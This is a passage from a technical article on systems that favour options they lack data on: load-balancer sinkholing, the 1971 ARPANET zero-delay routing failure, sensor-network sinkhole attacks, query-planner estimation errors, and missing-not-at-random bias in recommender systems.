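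Balancers that choose servers by response time need a similar correction. The Brightcove post *VIDEO LOAD BALANCING BEYOND HEALTH CHECKS* recommends recording response times only for successes and timeouts. A colleague of the engineer who wrote it suggested recording a failure's time only when it makes the server's average worse. Under either rule, a quick error can't improve a server's score.

All these corrections assume that the other servers can take the extra work. The half-broken server in the example still completes about 10 requests a second. If each of its errors counts for one second, it completes fewer than one, and the whole group's output falls from about 100 successes a second to 91. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for fewer errors when one server is faulty. Avoiding servers is more dangerous when their errors come from overload, because it puts more load on the rest.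 Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* warns that this can start a snowball effect. The same chapter advises overloaded servers to reject requests early and with little work. This protects them from crashing, but it produces quick errors, which lead least-loaded balancing to send them more traffic.

Once such a collapse has begun, a small drop in traffic may not end it. In Google's example, a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second starts crashing at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy at any moment, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover. In this situation, the widely used load balancer Envoy defaults to using every server again if at least half are failing their health checks, according to Brightcove. When nearly all servers seem to have failed at once, the cause is more likely to be the check itself or something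 outside the servers.

### Testing servers and asking them for reports

Brightcove notes that if a balancer's only information about servers comes from its own traffic, the health score of a server it has stopped using can stay at zero forever. The planner's 60-minute estimate for a road nobody took can get stuck in the same way. Google's fix avoids this because errors drop out of the count after a while, and the balancer then sends the server another request as a trial.

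Another solution is health checks, which are test requests that the balancer sends at regular intervals, whether or not it is using the server. In a setup that Brightcove describes, Amazon's balancer checks each server every 30 seconds, removes it after two failures in a row and restores it after ten successes in a row. This works well for a server that has stopped completely, but a server that fails one request in ten at random would take 55 minutes, on average, to fail two checks in a row. Many engineers also use checks that test only whether the server can respond, and a server may pass these while failing every real request.

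In Google's weighted round robin, each server includes its current request rate, error rate and processor use in its responses. Clients send more traffic to servers that complete more successful requests per second of processor time, and penalize servers for failures. Without the penalty, a server that fails many of its requests could look as capable as a healthy one. For example, a healthy server might complete 10 requests a second using 50% of its processor, while another fails half its requests, using almost no processor time on the failures, and completes 5 a second using 25%. Both complete 20 requests per second of processor time.

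These reports also include work from other clients, which the client's own count leaves out. A client that has sent a server no requests counts zero, even if a hundred other clients have filled that server with work. Google found that in large services using least-loaded balancing, the busiest server used twice as much processor time as the least busy, which was about as bad as sending requests to each server in turn.

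Prequal, the Google load balancer that Wydrowski and colleagues describe, gets fresher information by having clients send short probes to randomly chosen servers as they send requests. Each probed server replies with the number of requests it is handling for all clients and an estimate of its response time, based on requests it has just finished. The client keeps up to 16 recent replies. It rules out servers with unusually many requests in progress, then picks the remaining server with the shortest estimated response time. Because the probes go to random servers, a server that has received little traffic is as likely to be measured as any other.

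The client's stock of replies can still become unrepresentative. The client uses up replies from lightly loaded servers first, which leaves mostly replies from busy ones, so Prequal regularly discards the worst reply. It also discards old replies, after one second in the published tests. If fewer than two replies remain, the recommended fallback is to pick a server at random, which gives no advantage to a server with no data.

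In a test with 100 clients and 100 servers, Wydrowski and colleagues raised the load in steps to 1.74 times the processor capacity reserved for the service. At the highest load, more than a quarter of requests failed under weighted round robin. None failed under Prequal, which used spare capacity on machines whose other programs were idle. When YouTube's homepage service switched from weighted round robin to Prequal, the response times of its slowest requests fell by 40–50% and most errors disappeared.

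Probing alone doesn't prevent sinkholing, however. A server that fails requests quickly has few in progress, so an accurate reply to a probe makes it look free. Wydrowski and colleagues acknowledge this and say that Prequal includes extra rules against it, but they don't describe them in detail.

A balancer may also lose its list of servers. The online retailer Zalando balances about a million requests a second from the client side, using a list supplied by Kubernetes, the software that manages its servers. If Kubernetes stops responding, the balancer keeps the last good list, according to Zalando's *Client-Side Load Balancing at a Million Requests Per Second* (2026). Some servers on that list may be gone, but connections to them fail and the client can try another. If the balancer switched to an empty list instead, the Kubernetes fault would stop all traffic.

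### The ARPANET's zero-delay node

The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had a similar failure in 1971. Small computers called Interface Message Processors (IMPs) relayed messages between its sites. Each IMP regularly sent its neighbors a list of the delays it expected to every destination. A neighbor added the delay on the line between them and used whichever route had the lowest total.

The best record is a memo by McQuillan (1973), an engineer at BBN, the company that built and ran the IMPs. *Software checksumming in the IMP and network reliability* reports that the IMP at Harvard had faulty memory and sometimes sent routing messages containing only zeros. Its neighbors treated these as zero delay to every destination, which made Harvard look like the best route to everywhere. McQuillan writes that "the whole network was in a shambles" once this information had spread.

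Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, gave a shorter account half a century later in a mailing-list message, *Somebody probably asked before* (Cerf, 2023). He recalled that one IMP, which he tentatively identified as "(harvard?)", had announced that it was zero hops from all the others. McQuillan's memo, written two years after the event, confirms that it was Harvard but describes the false value as a delay, not a number of hops.

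The faulty memory produced zeros, and zero was the best value a route could have. BBN's remedy was a checksum, a number that the sender calculates from a message's contents and the receiver recalculates to detect changes. In 1973, BBN's checksum for ordinary packets was the sum of the words in the packet plus the number of words. A plain sum would have accepted a packet of zeros with a checksum of zero, but adding the word count meant that a packet of zeros needed a nonzero checksum.

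McQuillan also describes a network-wide failure that checksums did not prevent. A broken instruction in one IMP's program filled its routing messages with random data. The IMP calculated correct checksums for this data, so its neighbors accepted it, and the network did no useful work until somebody halted the machine. BBN then changed the program to calculate the checksum from the routing values as it worked them out, and to compare that with what was in memory before sending. Each IMP also began checking its routing code before running it, and requested a fresh copy from a neighbor if the code had changed.

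These measures detect damage to a message or a program. They don't test whether a route with a low reported delay delivers messages, so they offer little protection against a node that reports false delays.

### Sinkhole attacks

Sensor networks are especially vulnerable to that kind of lie. Their small, often battery-powered devices pass readings by radio from one to the next until they reach a base station. Because nearly all the traffic has the same destination, one attractive route can capture the traffic from a large area. Karlof and Wagner (2003), in *Secure Routing in Wireless Sensor Networks*, introduced the term "sinkhole attack" for making a compromised node look like an especially good route so that it draws in the surrounding traffic, which the attacker can then read, alter or discard. Under one routing method they studied, advertising a cost of zero is enough, as it was at Harvard.

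A sender can protect itself by verifying delivery instead of trusting the route quality that nodes advertise. If the base station confirms the readings it receives, with confirmations that nodes along the way can't forge, the sender can compare how many it sent with how many arrived. It can then abandon a route that loses readings, however good the advertised quality. The same comparison identifies the broken server in the ten-server example, which completes none of its 1,000 requests a second, while each healthy server completes all 10 of its own.

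Karlof and Wagner note that an attacker with a powerful transmitter can pass delivery checks by providing a route that really is fast and reliable, then suppress only the readings that matter. Sending copies of each reading along separate paths makes this harder, because the attacker has to control a node on every path.

They conclude that the best solution is to design the network so that a node gains nothing from false advertisements. In geographic routing, for example, each node passes readings toward the base station's physical location, so advertising an efficient route attracts no traffic. A node can still report a false location, unless the network's builders place the nodes in a known pattern, such as a grid, from which each node can work out its neighbors' positions.

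## Database planners that prefer the query plans they know least about

The Harvard computer attracted traffic by reporting a false delay. A database can choose a poor query plan even when all its recorded figures are correct, because it estimates that a plan will take little work wherever it has no measurements.

Most business databases keep their data in tables, and people query them in SQL, a language for describing the rows they want without saying how to find them. The query planner, also called the query optimizer, chooses the method. A single query can have hundreds or thousands of possible plans, all of which return the same rows (Haas, Ilyas and colleagues, 2009, *Discovering and Exploiting Statistical Properties for Query Optimization in Relational Databases*). The planner estimates how much work each plan would take and runs the one with the lowest estimate.

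A query's running time depends mostly on how many rows each step handles. To find certain cars in a table, a database can read the whole table or use an index, a sorted structure that points to the matching rows. According to Haas and colleagues, the index is usually faster than a full read until the matching rows exceed about 10% of the table. The planner therefore needs each condition's selectivity, the share of rows that pass it.

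Row counts matter even more for a join, which matches rows from two tables. A nested-loop join reads all of one table for each row of the other, which takes a billion comparisons for tables of 50,000 and 20,000 rows. A hash join builds a lookup table from one side and then reads the other side once, so it handles about 70,000 rows. Stillger, Lohman and colleagues say in *LEO*, a 2001 paper on IBM's database DB2, that cost estimates are off by 10 or 15% at most when the row counts are right, but that the row counts can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

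### Red Honda Accords

Databases usually keep statistics on single columns, such as the number of distinct values and how often the common ones occur. Queries combine conditions, and there are far too many combinations to store a joint statistic for each. The planner therefore estimates the fraction of rows that meet all the conditions by multiplying the fractions that meet each one (their selectivities), which is correct only if the conditions are independent.

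Markl, Megiddo and colleagues, in *Consistently Estimating the Selectivity of Conjuncts of Predicates* (2005), give the example of a search for red Honda Accords. If a table has 10 makes, 100 models and 10 colors, all equally common, the planner's estimate is

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

But only Honda makes Accords, so every car that meets the model condition also meets the make condition. About 1 car in 1,000 meets the color condition as well, down from 1 in 100 for make and model alone. In a table of a million cars, the planner estimates 100 rows, but the query returns about 1,000.

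Multiplying can also overestimate the number of rows. The planner would estimate 1,000 rows for Toyota Accords, although there are none. But people mostly search for things that exist, and they combine conditions that are often true of the same rows, so the product tends to be too low.

### The flight from knowledge to ignorance

A low estimate does the most damage when the planner compares it with a measured one. For example, a query might have three conditions on a table of a million rows, where 10% of rows pass the first condition, 20% the second and 25% the third. Plan A uses indexes to find the rows that pass the first and second conditions, then fetches those rows and checks the third. Plan B uses indexes for the first and third conditions, then fetches the rows and checks the second. The database has a joint statistic for the first and second conditions but none for the first and third.

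| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Joint selectivity the planner uses | 0.05 (measured) | 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 (assumed) |
| True joint selectivity | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Rows the planner expects to fetch | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Rows the plan really fetches | 50,000 | 80,000 |

The planner picks plan B because it estimates that B will take half the work of plan A, but B actually takes 60% more. The accurate measurement of plan A's pair raised A's estimate above B's. Without that measurement, the planner would have multiplied there too, got 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and correctly chosen plan A.

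Markl and colleagues named this bias "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance". The errors behind it mostly run in one direction and affect only the plans that haven't been measured, so unlike the optimizer's curse, it doesn't depend on random errors.

DB2 could make this mistake even with both joint statistics on file. Plans A and B return the same final rows, so the planner needs a single estimate of how many there will be, but plan A's statistic gives 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 and plan B's gives 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016. To keep its comparisons consistent, DB2 used one joint statistic and ignored any other that partly overlapped it. It then multiplied separate estimates for a pair even though it had a joint statistic for it.

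### The maximum-entropy repair

Markl and colleagues replaced DB2's rule with a method that uses all the statistics at once. Three conditions divide the rows into eight groups, from rows that pass all three to rows that pass none. Each known selectivity is the sum of some of the groups' shares. For example, the share that passes the first and second conditions is the share that passes all three plus the share that passes only those two. Many sets of eight shares usually fit the known sums, and the method picks the set with the highest entropy,

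H = −Σ x log x

where x is the share of rows in a group. Entropy is highest when the shares are as even as the known figures allow, so the solution contains no correlation that the statistics don't require.

In the paper's example, the single selectivities are again 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. The joint selectivity is 0.05 for the first and second conditions and 0.03 for the first and third. The method estimates that 0.05 × 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.015 of the rows pass all three. Of the rows that pass the first condition, 50% also pass the second and 30% pass the third, and the method assumes that the second and third conditions are independent within that set. When all three pairs have joint statistics, no such formula exists. A program then adjusts a trial solution to fit one known figure at a time, and repeats this until the changes become negligible. The work grows exponentially with the number of conditions,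 and the basic version became impractical above about ten.

The researchers tested the method on a real database of 143,309 cars, with 200 queries from a Department of Motor Vehicles, each of which specified a make, a model and a color. The median errors, in rows, were:

| Joint statistics available | DB2's method | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 788 | 788 |
| Make and model | 42 | 42 |
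| Make and model, model and color | 44 | 9 |
| All three pairs | 43 | 6 |

DB2 gained nothing from the second and third statistics. With all three pairs available, the researchers then ran the full queries, which also used up to three other tables. Maximum entropy made little or no difference to 92 of the 200 queries, but many ran two to five times as fast, and nine ran more than ten times as fast.

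But the method can't supply a correlation that nobody has measured. With no joint statistic for plan B's pair of conditions, it again gives 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and the planner still picks plan B. Markl and colleagues acknowledge that without detailed statistics their method reduces to assuming independence. Although that assumption favors no particular correlation, it favors the unmeasured plan if conditions in real queries tend to hold for the same rows.

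A neutral fallback would allow for that tendency. *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2015) reports that many planners raise the product by a damping factor, on the reasoning that independence becomes less certain as conditions are added. For example, a planner that took the square root of the weaker condition's selectivity would estimate plan B at 0.1 × √0.25 = 0.05, the same as plan A.

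A database system can also check whether a missing statistic matters before collecting it. Haas and colleagues describe a test, built for Microsoft's SQL Server, that runs the planner twice, first with every unknown selectivity close to 0 and then with every one close to 1. If the two chosen plans have similar estimated costs, the existing statistics are good enough. If not, the system collects the statistics that affect the most expensive steps. In the example, the planner would choose plan B at almost no cost the first time and plan A at 50,000 rows the second time. Because those estimates are far apart, plan B's missing statistic is worth collecting.

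### Rows newer than the statistics

Databases collect statistics periodically, so the statistics don't yet cover the newest rows. Suppose a shop's database last collected them on Sunday night. By Friday it has 50,000 new orders, and a clerk requests every order since Monday, along with each customer's name. The dates in the statistics end on Sunday, so a planner that relies on them estimates that almost no rows match. These data are missing not at random (MNAR), because an order's date determines whether the statistics cover it.

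Suppose the shop has 20,000 customers and the planner rounds its estimate of the number of orders up to one, as the PostgreSQL database does with any estimate below one row. For one order, a nested-loop join reads 20,000 rows and a hash join handles 20,001, so the planner picks the nested loop. If there are actually 50,000 orders, the nested loop makes the billion comparisons calculated earlier, while the hash join would have handled 70,000 rows.

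Stillger and colleagues describe a milder case. The statistics for a sales table recorded 2,100 rows, but the table had grown to 17,949 after heavy December sales. The planner expected 290 December rows, but there were 11,083. When DB2 has no statistics, or expects them to be out of date, it can estimate a table's size from its file size, which at least grows as people add rows.

Some planners instead test conditions on a random sample of rows, and they need a rule for when no sampled row matches. HyPer, one of the systems that Leis and colleagues examined, keeps a sample of 1,000 rows from each table. If none of them meets a condition, HyPer falls back on what the researchers call "magic constants", which are fixed guesses with no theoretical basis. Even when 0.3% of a table's rows meet a condition, about one sample in twenty will contain none of them, and in the largest table the researchers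 used, 0.3% is more than 100,000 rows. In most of the cases where HyPer went wrong, though, the matching rows really were rare, about one in 100,000 or one in a million.

### Learning only from the plans that ran

LEO, the prototype that Stillger and colleagues built for DB2, saves the planner's row estimate for each step of a query and counts the rows that the step actually handles. If the two differ by more than 5%, LEO stores a correction factor. For instance, if the planner estimated that 25% of rows would pass a condition and 50% did, the planner doubles that estimate in later queries. Counting added less than 5% to running times. In the December example, the corrections led the planner to replace a nested-loop join with a hash join, which made the query more than ten times as fast. The largest speedup in their tests was 14-fold.

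LEO creates a feedback loop because the planner's choices determine which estimates get corrected. After one run of plan B, the planner would have the true figure of 80,000 rows and would switch to plan A. But suppose other indexes also allow plan C, estimated at 30,000 rows but actually 90,000, and plan D, estimated at 40,000 but actually 120,000. Once plan B's estimate is corrected, plan C has the lowest estimate, and once plan C's is corrected, plan D does. The planner reaches plan A only on the fourth run, and the first two corrections, though accurate, each lead it to a worse plan.

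*Xplus* (Herodotou and Babu, 2010) warns that mixing a few measured row counts with estimates can produce worse plans than using estimates alone. It also describes the opposite problem, in which the planner overestimates a plan's cost and never runs it, so LEO never corrects the estimate. The same thing happened with the road that a navigation app wrongly scored at 60 minutes. The search can then stall even if a better plan exists, because the plan with the lowest estimated cost needs only row counts that the system already has, and running it adds no information. The paper calls this a livelock.

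The worst plans may leave no record. LEO saves its counts after a query completes, so it learns nothing from a query that a user gives up on and cancels.

Herodotou and Babu's own system, Xplus, runs some plans to collect missing row counts. It groups plans that depend on the same counts, so that one run can provide enough information to evaluate a whole group, and it usually needs to run only part of a plan. For one complex benchmark query, PostgreSQL has about 250,000 valid plans, which fall into 36 groups. Xplus ran eight partial plans, which gave it enough true row counts to evaluate all 250,000, and found one 2.3 times as fast as PostgreSQL's original choice. The extra runs make sense for a slow report that a company runs every night, but not for a query that runs only once.

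### How much damage bad estimates do

Leis and colleagues tested five database systems on 113 queries, using data from the Internet Movie Database. Most estimates for conditions on a single table were close to the truth, but those for joins were much worse. PostgreSQL was wrong by a factor of ten or more in 16% of cases with one join, 32% with two and 52% with three. All five systems tended to underestimate the size of the results of multiple joins. One reason is that none of them could detect correlations between tables, such as the fact that actors born in Paris are likely to appear in French films.

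Most of the queries that timed out had the same problem as the shop's query, a nested-loop join that PostgreSQL chose because it estimated very few rows. When the researchers banned nested-loop joins that don't use an index, the timeouts stopped and no query became slower. With that ban and a fix for undersized hash tables, fewer than 4% of queries took more than twice as long as they would have with true row counts. When the researchers then added more indexes, that share rose to about 40%. The indexes made queries faster overall, but they also increased the number of plans the planner could misjudge.

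Partial improvements to the estimates may not help. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Re-optimization*, Perron, Shang and colleagues (2019) gave PostgreSQL perfect row counts for every join of up to three tables in the same benchmark, but total running time barely improved. They point out that the planner can still pass over a good plan if it underestimates the cost of a single bad one. Twenty queries accounted for more than 95% of the execution time lost to bad estimates. In simulation, replanning queries partway through when row counts were very different from the estimates cut the total time for the 20 slowest queries by 27%.

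The film benchmark is harder than many real workloads. Lee, Dutt and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Cardinality Estimation on Execution Plans*, tested SQL Server on 17 sets of queries, six of them from real users. In databases that store data by row, replacing the planner's estimates with exact row counts made 13% of queries run at least twice as fast and 5% at least ten times as fast. The share that at least doubled in speed was above 20% in six of the sets and zero in one. For queries that at least doubled in speed and for which the planner made more than 100 estimates, correcting 1–5% of the estimates was enough to produce the same plan as correcting them all.

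SQL Server can also delay some decisions until it has real counts. Its adaptive join reads one input first and then chooses between a nested loop and a hash join. Lee and colleagues found that this alone doubled the speed of fewer than 1% of queries, compared with 14% when the planner also had exact counts. An adaptive join can change the method used for one join, but it can't fix a bad join order.

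A planner can also work without these estimates. *Analyzing Query Optimizer Performance in the Presence and Absence of Cardinality Estimates* (Datta, Tsan and colleagues, 2023) compares PostgreSQL's planner with a simple set of rules that uses only table sizes and the links between tables. The rules favor joins in which each row of one table matches a single row of the other, because such a join can't produce more rows than the first table has. A planner that follows them never compares a measured plan with a guessed one. The table shows total running times on the film benchmark, with the riskier join methods restricted, as multiples of the time with true row counts.

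| | PostgreSQL's estimates | No estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Without indexes | 1.07 | 1.28 |
| With indexes | 1.88 | 3.02 |

Estimates clearly helped when indexes were available, and much less without them. But when Datta and colleagues let PostgreSQL choose any join method without indexes, its estimates made the benchmark about five times slower than simple rules that used no estimates. The planner underestimated row counts and so chose nested loops for 104 of the 864 joins, compared with 4 under the simple rules. Allowing only hash joins cut the benchmark's total time with estimates by 81%.

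### Learned planners and uncertainty

Since LEO, researchers have built planners around machine-learning models trained on past queries. In *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?*, Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger (2024) found that PostgreSQL's ordinary planner beat existing learned ones in almost all experiments, though the results depended on how they divided the queries between training and testing. A trained model has a problem similar to LEO's, since it has the least evidence about plans unlike those in its training data. Some researchers therefore add a step that estimates how reliable each predicted cost is and removes the riskiest plans before the planner chooses.

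Some current products use LEO's basic method. The database StarRocks, for example, records figures from a query's execution and reuses them for later queries with similar plans, according to StarRocks' *Query Feedback*.

The PostgreSQL wiki's *Pgconfdev2026 Feedback-based Query Optimization* (2026) summarizes a debate about planner feedback among PostgreSQL developers at a conference in May 2026. Vladimir Churyukin objected that past queries are a poor guide to future ones and preferred to improve the existing statistics. Alena Rybakina described a method that runs part of a query, gives the planner the resulting counts and has it plan again. After a few rounds, this produced acceptable plans for queries that previously would not finish, and LEO could not have learned from those queries.

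Mark Dilger suggested that a planner should use a distribution of possible row counts instead of a single number, and asked whether it could accept a slightly slower plan to reduce the risk of a terrible one. In the earlier example, plan A is known to fetch 50,000 rows. Plan B could fetch between 0 and 100,000, because the number of rows that meet both conditions can't exceed the number that meet the stricter one. A planner that considered this whole range and gave extra weight to its upper end would choose plan A.

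## Recommender systems and the ratings people never gave

A recommender system lacks ratings for films its users have never watched, just as a database planner lacks row counts for plans it has never run. Users skip many of those films because they expect to dislike them.

Recommender systems choose a few songs, films or products from a catalog of thousands to show each user. Many of them use collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's rating of an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and nearly all of its cells are empty. The standard method fits a model to the filled cells, predicts the empty ones and recommends the items with the highest predictions.

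The ratings are missing not at random (MNAR) because people mostly choose and rate items they expect to like. A model trained only on the recorded ratings learns what people think of items they chose, then applies those patterns to items they passed over.

Suppose a listener would give five stars to 50 songs and one star to another 50, and rates 40% of the songs they love and 10% of those they dislike. The system records 20 fives and 5 ones, which average 4.2, while the true mean across all 100 songs is 3. The 75 unrated songs include 30 the listener would love and 45 they would dislike, so their mean is only 2.6. A system that uses the observed average as its fallback value overrates the unrated songs by an average of 1.6 stars, and it picks new recommendations from those songs.

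### Ten random songs

Measuring this bias requires ratings of songs that listeners didn't choose. Yahoo collected some in 2006 through LaunchCast, an internet radio service where listeners could rate each song as it played to influence what their personal station played next. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) reports that 35,786 listeners joined the study through a link in the player, answered a questionnaire, and then rated ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each.

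*Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) describes a dataset with about 250,000 ratings that 15,400 listeners gave to songs they chose themselves, and 54,000 ratings that 5,400 of the same listeners gave to random songs. High ratings were far rarer among the random songs.

There is little sign that listeners rated songs more harshly in the survey than on the radio. In about 1,700 cases, a listener rated a random song that they had already rated on LaunchCast, and the two ratings agreed well. Marlin and colleagues caution that the overall difference between the survey and LaunchCast ratings doesn't by itself prove that ratings are missing not at random, since a richer model of listeners' tastes might account for it. They also rely on the questionnaire, in which 65% of listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

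Much of the shortage of low ratings probably arose before anyone decided whether to rate a song, because listeners had already trained their stations to avoid music they disliked. The list of 1,000 songs also left out any with fewer than 500 ratings, so the study offers no evidence about the obscure songs that recommenders have the least data about.

Marlin and Zemel trained five kinds of model on ratings of songs that people had chosen to rate. They tested each model on held-back ratings of chosen songs and on ratings of randomly selected songs. Three of the models assumed that ratings were missing at random. The other two learned how the chance that a rating is present depends on its value. One of the three simpler models best predicted ratings of chosen songs, but both of the more elaborate models beat all three on random songs. Anyone who tested only on held-back ratings of chosen songs,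 as most researchers did, would have picked the wrong model for recommending unfamiliar music.

### Counting every unclicked item as a mild dislike

Most users don't rate things, so there is far more data on clicks, views and purchases than on ratings, according to *DeepCF* (2019). Click data records no dislikes, so a model trained only on clicks could predict that everybody likes everything. Designers therefore have to fill the empty cells in the table of users and items, and they often use zero.

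Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, did this in a recommender for television shows. They set a viewer's preference to 1 for every show the viewer had watched and 0 for every other show. Each of these values also has a confidence, which determines how strongly it affects the model:

confidence = 1 + 40r

where r is the number of times the viewer has watched the show. An unwatched show has a confidence of 1 and a show watched once has 41, so each zero counts only as a mild dislike. But there are a great many zeros. A viewer who has watched 20 of 1,000 shows once each supplies 20 likes with a total weight of 820 and 980 supposed dislikes with a total weight of 980.

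Hu and colleagues knew that many of the zeros didn't mean dislike. A viewer may not have known that a show existed, or may have been watching something else at the same hour. They included the zeros because most of a viewer's real dislikes are among them. Twelve years later, *SamWalker++* (2020) still described this treatment as conventional. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey of the field by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), calls the underlying problem exposure bias, because people can't click on what they never saw.

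Scoring unclicked items at zero is the opposite error from assuming that unrated songs are as good as rated ones. In the 100-song example, a missing rating raises the probability of dislike only from 50% to 60%. A system that scores all 75 unrated songs at zero never plays the 30 that the listener would love, which makes the error as hard to notice as wrongly scoring a good road at 60 minutes.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

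A better estimate takes into account each rating's propensity, the probability that it ends up in the record. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied a method from medical statistics called inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each observed rating 1/p times, where p is its propensity. In the 100-song example, each five-star rating counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times and each one-star rating counts 1/0.1 = 10 times. The weighted mean is

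(20 × 2.5 × 5 + 5 × 10 × 1) / (20 × 2.5 + 5 × 10) = 300 / 100 = 3

which is the true mean. The 20 recorded fives stand in for all 50 loved songs, and the 5 recorded ones for all 50 disliked songs.

The same weights can correct a test of a recommender's accuracy. Schnabel and colleagues used a model to fill the gaps in a real set of film ratings and treated the completed table as the truth. They then hid 95% of it, making a one-star rating 64 times less likely to stay visible than a four- or five-star one. The ratings left visible had roughly the same mix of stars as the real data.

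They used the visible ratings to judge several deliberately flawed recommenders. Half of one recommender's five-star predictions were for films the user would rate one star. Another wrongly predicted five stars just as many times, but for films the user would rate four stars. The table shows their average errors, in stars.

| Films wrongly predicted to get five stars | True error | Error on visible ratings | Weighted error |
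|---|---|---|---|
| One-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Judged only on the visible ratings, the recommender that promoted films people hated looked about 16 times as accurate as the other one, but its true error was four times as large.

The researchers had to estimate the propensities for real data. On random Yahoo songs, a model trained with weights had a mean squared error of 0.989, compared with 1.891 for the same kind of model trained without them. The researchers also had 290 online workers shop for a coat in a simulated store, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Weighting reduced the error less in the coat experiment, from 1.202 to 1.093.

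The two tests got their propensities in different ways, which may partly explain the gap. For the Yahoo songs, the researchers set aside 5% of the random ratings to learn how common each star value really was, and then applied Bayes' rule. In the 100-song example, ones make up 20% of the recorded ratings, the listener has rated 25% of the songs, and half of all the songs deserve one star, so

P(rated | one star) = 0.20 × 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.10

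The first two numbers are in the record, but the third has to come from outside it, as with any self-censoring variable. For the coats, the researchers used no random ratings. They predicted who would rate what based on recorded facts, such as the shopper's age and the coat's color, so their predictions can't capture the influence of anything unrecorded.

Propensities don't have to be exact to be useful. If an analyst thought the listener rated 20% of disliked songs when the true figure was 10%, the weighted mean would be 3.7, still closer to the truth than the unweighted mean of 4.2. In the film simulations, weighted estimates of accuracy were never worse than unweighted ones, even with inaccurate propensities.

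The weighted mean is less reliable when propensities are close to zero. If the listener rates only 1% of disliked songs, there is a 60% chance that none of the 50 gets a rating. With 20 fives as before, the weighted mean is then 5. If one disliked song gets a rating, that rating counts 100 times and the mean falls to 2.3. With two it falls to 1.8, so no possible outcome is close to 3. Deliberately overestimating the smallest propensities limits the weights and makes the estimate vary less, but adds some bias. If the propensity is exactly zero, as for a song that the station never plays, there is no rating to weight.

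### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation combines weights with predictions. A model first guesses a rating for every song, and the recorded ratings then correct the guesses:

estimate = average over all songs of [guess + (rating − guess) / p]

The correction (rating − guess) / p, where p is the song's propensity to be rated, applies only to rated songs. Suppose the model guesses 4.2 for all 100 songs. Each of the 20 songs rated 5 adds 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, and each of the 5 songs rated 1 subtracts 3.2 / 0.1 = 32. The corrections total 40 − 160 = −120, or −1.2 per song, which lowers the estimate from 4.2 to 3. If the guesses are right, rating − guess is zero for every rated song, so wrong propensities don't change the estimate.

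The table gives the estimate for each combination, where the wrong propensity is 25% for every song.

| | Correct propensities | Wrong propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 3 | 3 |
| Guess of 4.2 for every song | 3 | 4.2 |

The method therefore works if either the guesses or the propensities are right, but it offers no guarantee if both are wrong. *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random* (2019) adapted it for training recommenders by adding a second model, trained together with the recommender, that guesses how large the recommender's error would be on each missing rating. Good guesses also reduce the problem of small propensities, because the large weights then multiply small corrections. The problem returns when the guesses are poor, and *StableDR* (2022) showed that extremely small propensities can make the method's bias and variance grow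 without limit.

### Causes that nobody recorded

The estimated propensities and predicted ratings can both be wrong even when the analyst has fitted the records perfectly. Suppose 100 shoppers see the same expensive coat. Fifty are well paid, would give it five stars, and each have a 40% chance of rating it. The other 50 would give it one star and each have a 10% chance of rating it. If the shop's records don't include salary or anything else that distinguishes the two groups, its best estimates are a propensity of 25% and a rating of 4.2 for everyone. Inverse-propensity weighting and doubly robust estimation then both give a mean of 4.2, although the true mean is 3.

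A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that affects both whether somebody interacts with an item and what they think of it. Li (2026) gives salary as an example in *PUID*. Researchers can deal with hidden confounding by collecting ratings in a randomized trial, but this is expensive. They can also assume a limit on how far the true weights can be from the estimated ones, and train the recommender for the worst case within that limit.

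In the coat example, every estimated weight is 1/0.25 = 4, while the true weights are 2.5 and 10. If the analyst allows weights from 2 to 10, the mean could be anywhere from 2.8 to 4.8, which includes the true mean. Allowing only weights from 3 to 5 narrows the range to 3.8 to 4.5, which excludes it. The analyst can't tell from the shop's data which limits are right, and *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that these methods are only as good as such assumptions.

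Earlier methods used one limit for everyone, while Li sets a separate limit for each pair of user and item, on the assumption that hidden factors matter little where the recorded features already predict exposure well. This outperformed existing methods on three real datasets without any randomized data. The assumption is weakest for rare events. If 1% of a group rates an item, predicting "no rating" is correct for 99% of them. But a hidden factor could split the group into halves with a 1.9% and a 0.1% chance of rating it, and the correct weights for those halves differ by a factor of 19.

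A model may also have to score cases unlike those it learned from. Online shops use models to predict how likely a shopper is to buy an item after clicking on it. Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out that these models train only on clicked items but must score every candidate, including items people ignored because of a dull title.

In *Unveiling Extraneous Sampling Bias with Data Missing-Not-At-Random* (2025), Zheng, Yang and colleagues found a related problem in doubly robust methods, which assume that the user-item pairs in training are the same ones the system will later make predictions for. In practice, the two sets may overlap little or not at all. The researchers proved that the standard estimate is then biased even if every propensity and guessed error is correct. Their version treats the training pairs as a sample from a larger population, and it gave more accurate results on real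 data, including a large industrial dataset. It still requires the old and new pairs to have the same joint distribution of features and ratings, so it isn't guaranteed to work for a new kind of music that attracts a different audience.

### Training on reactions to its own choices

On a live platform, the recommender also affects which ratings exist, because people react mainly to what it shows them. It then trains on those reactions, which creates a feedback loop.

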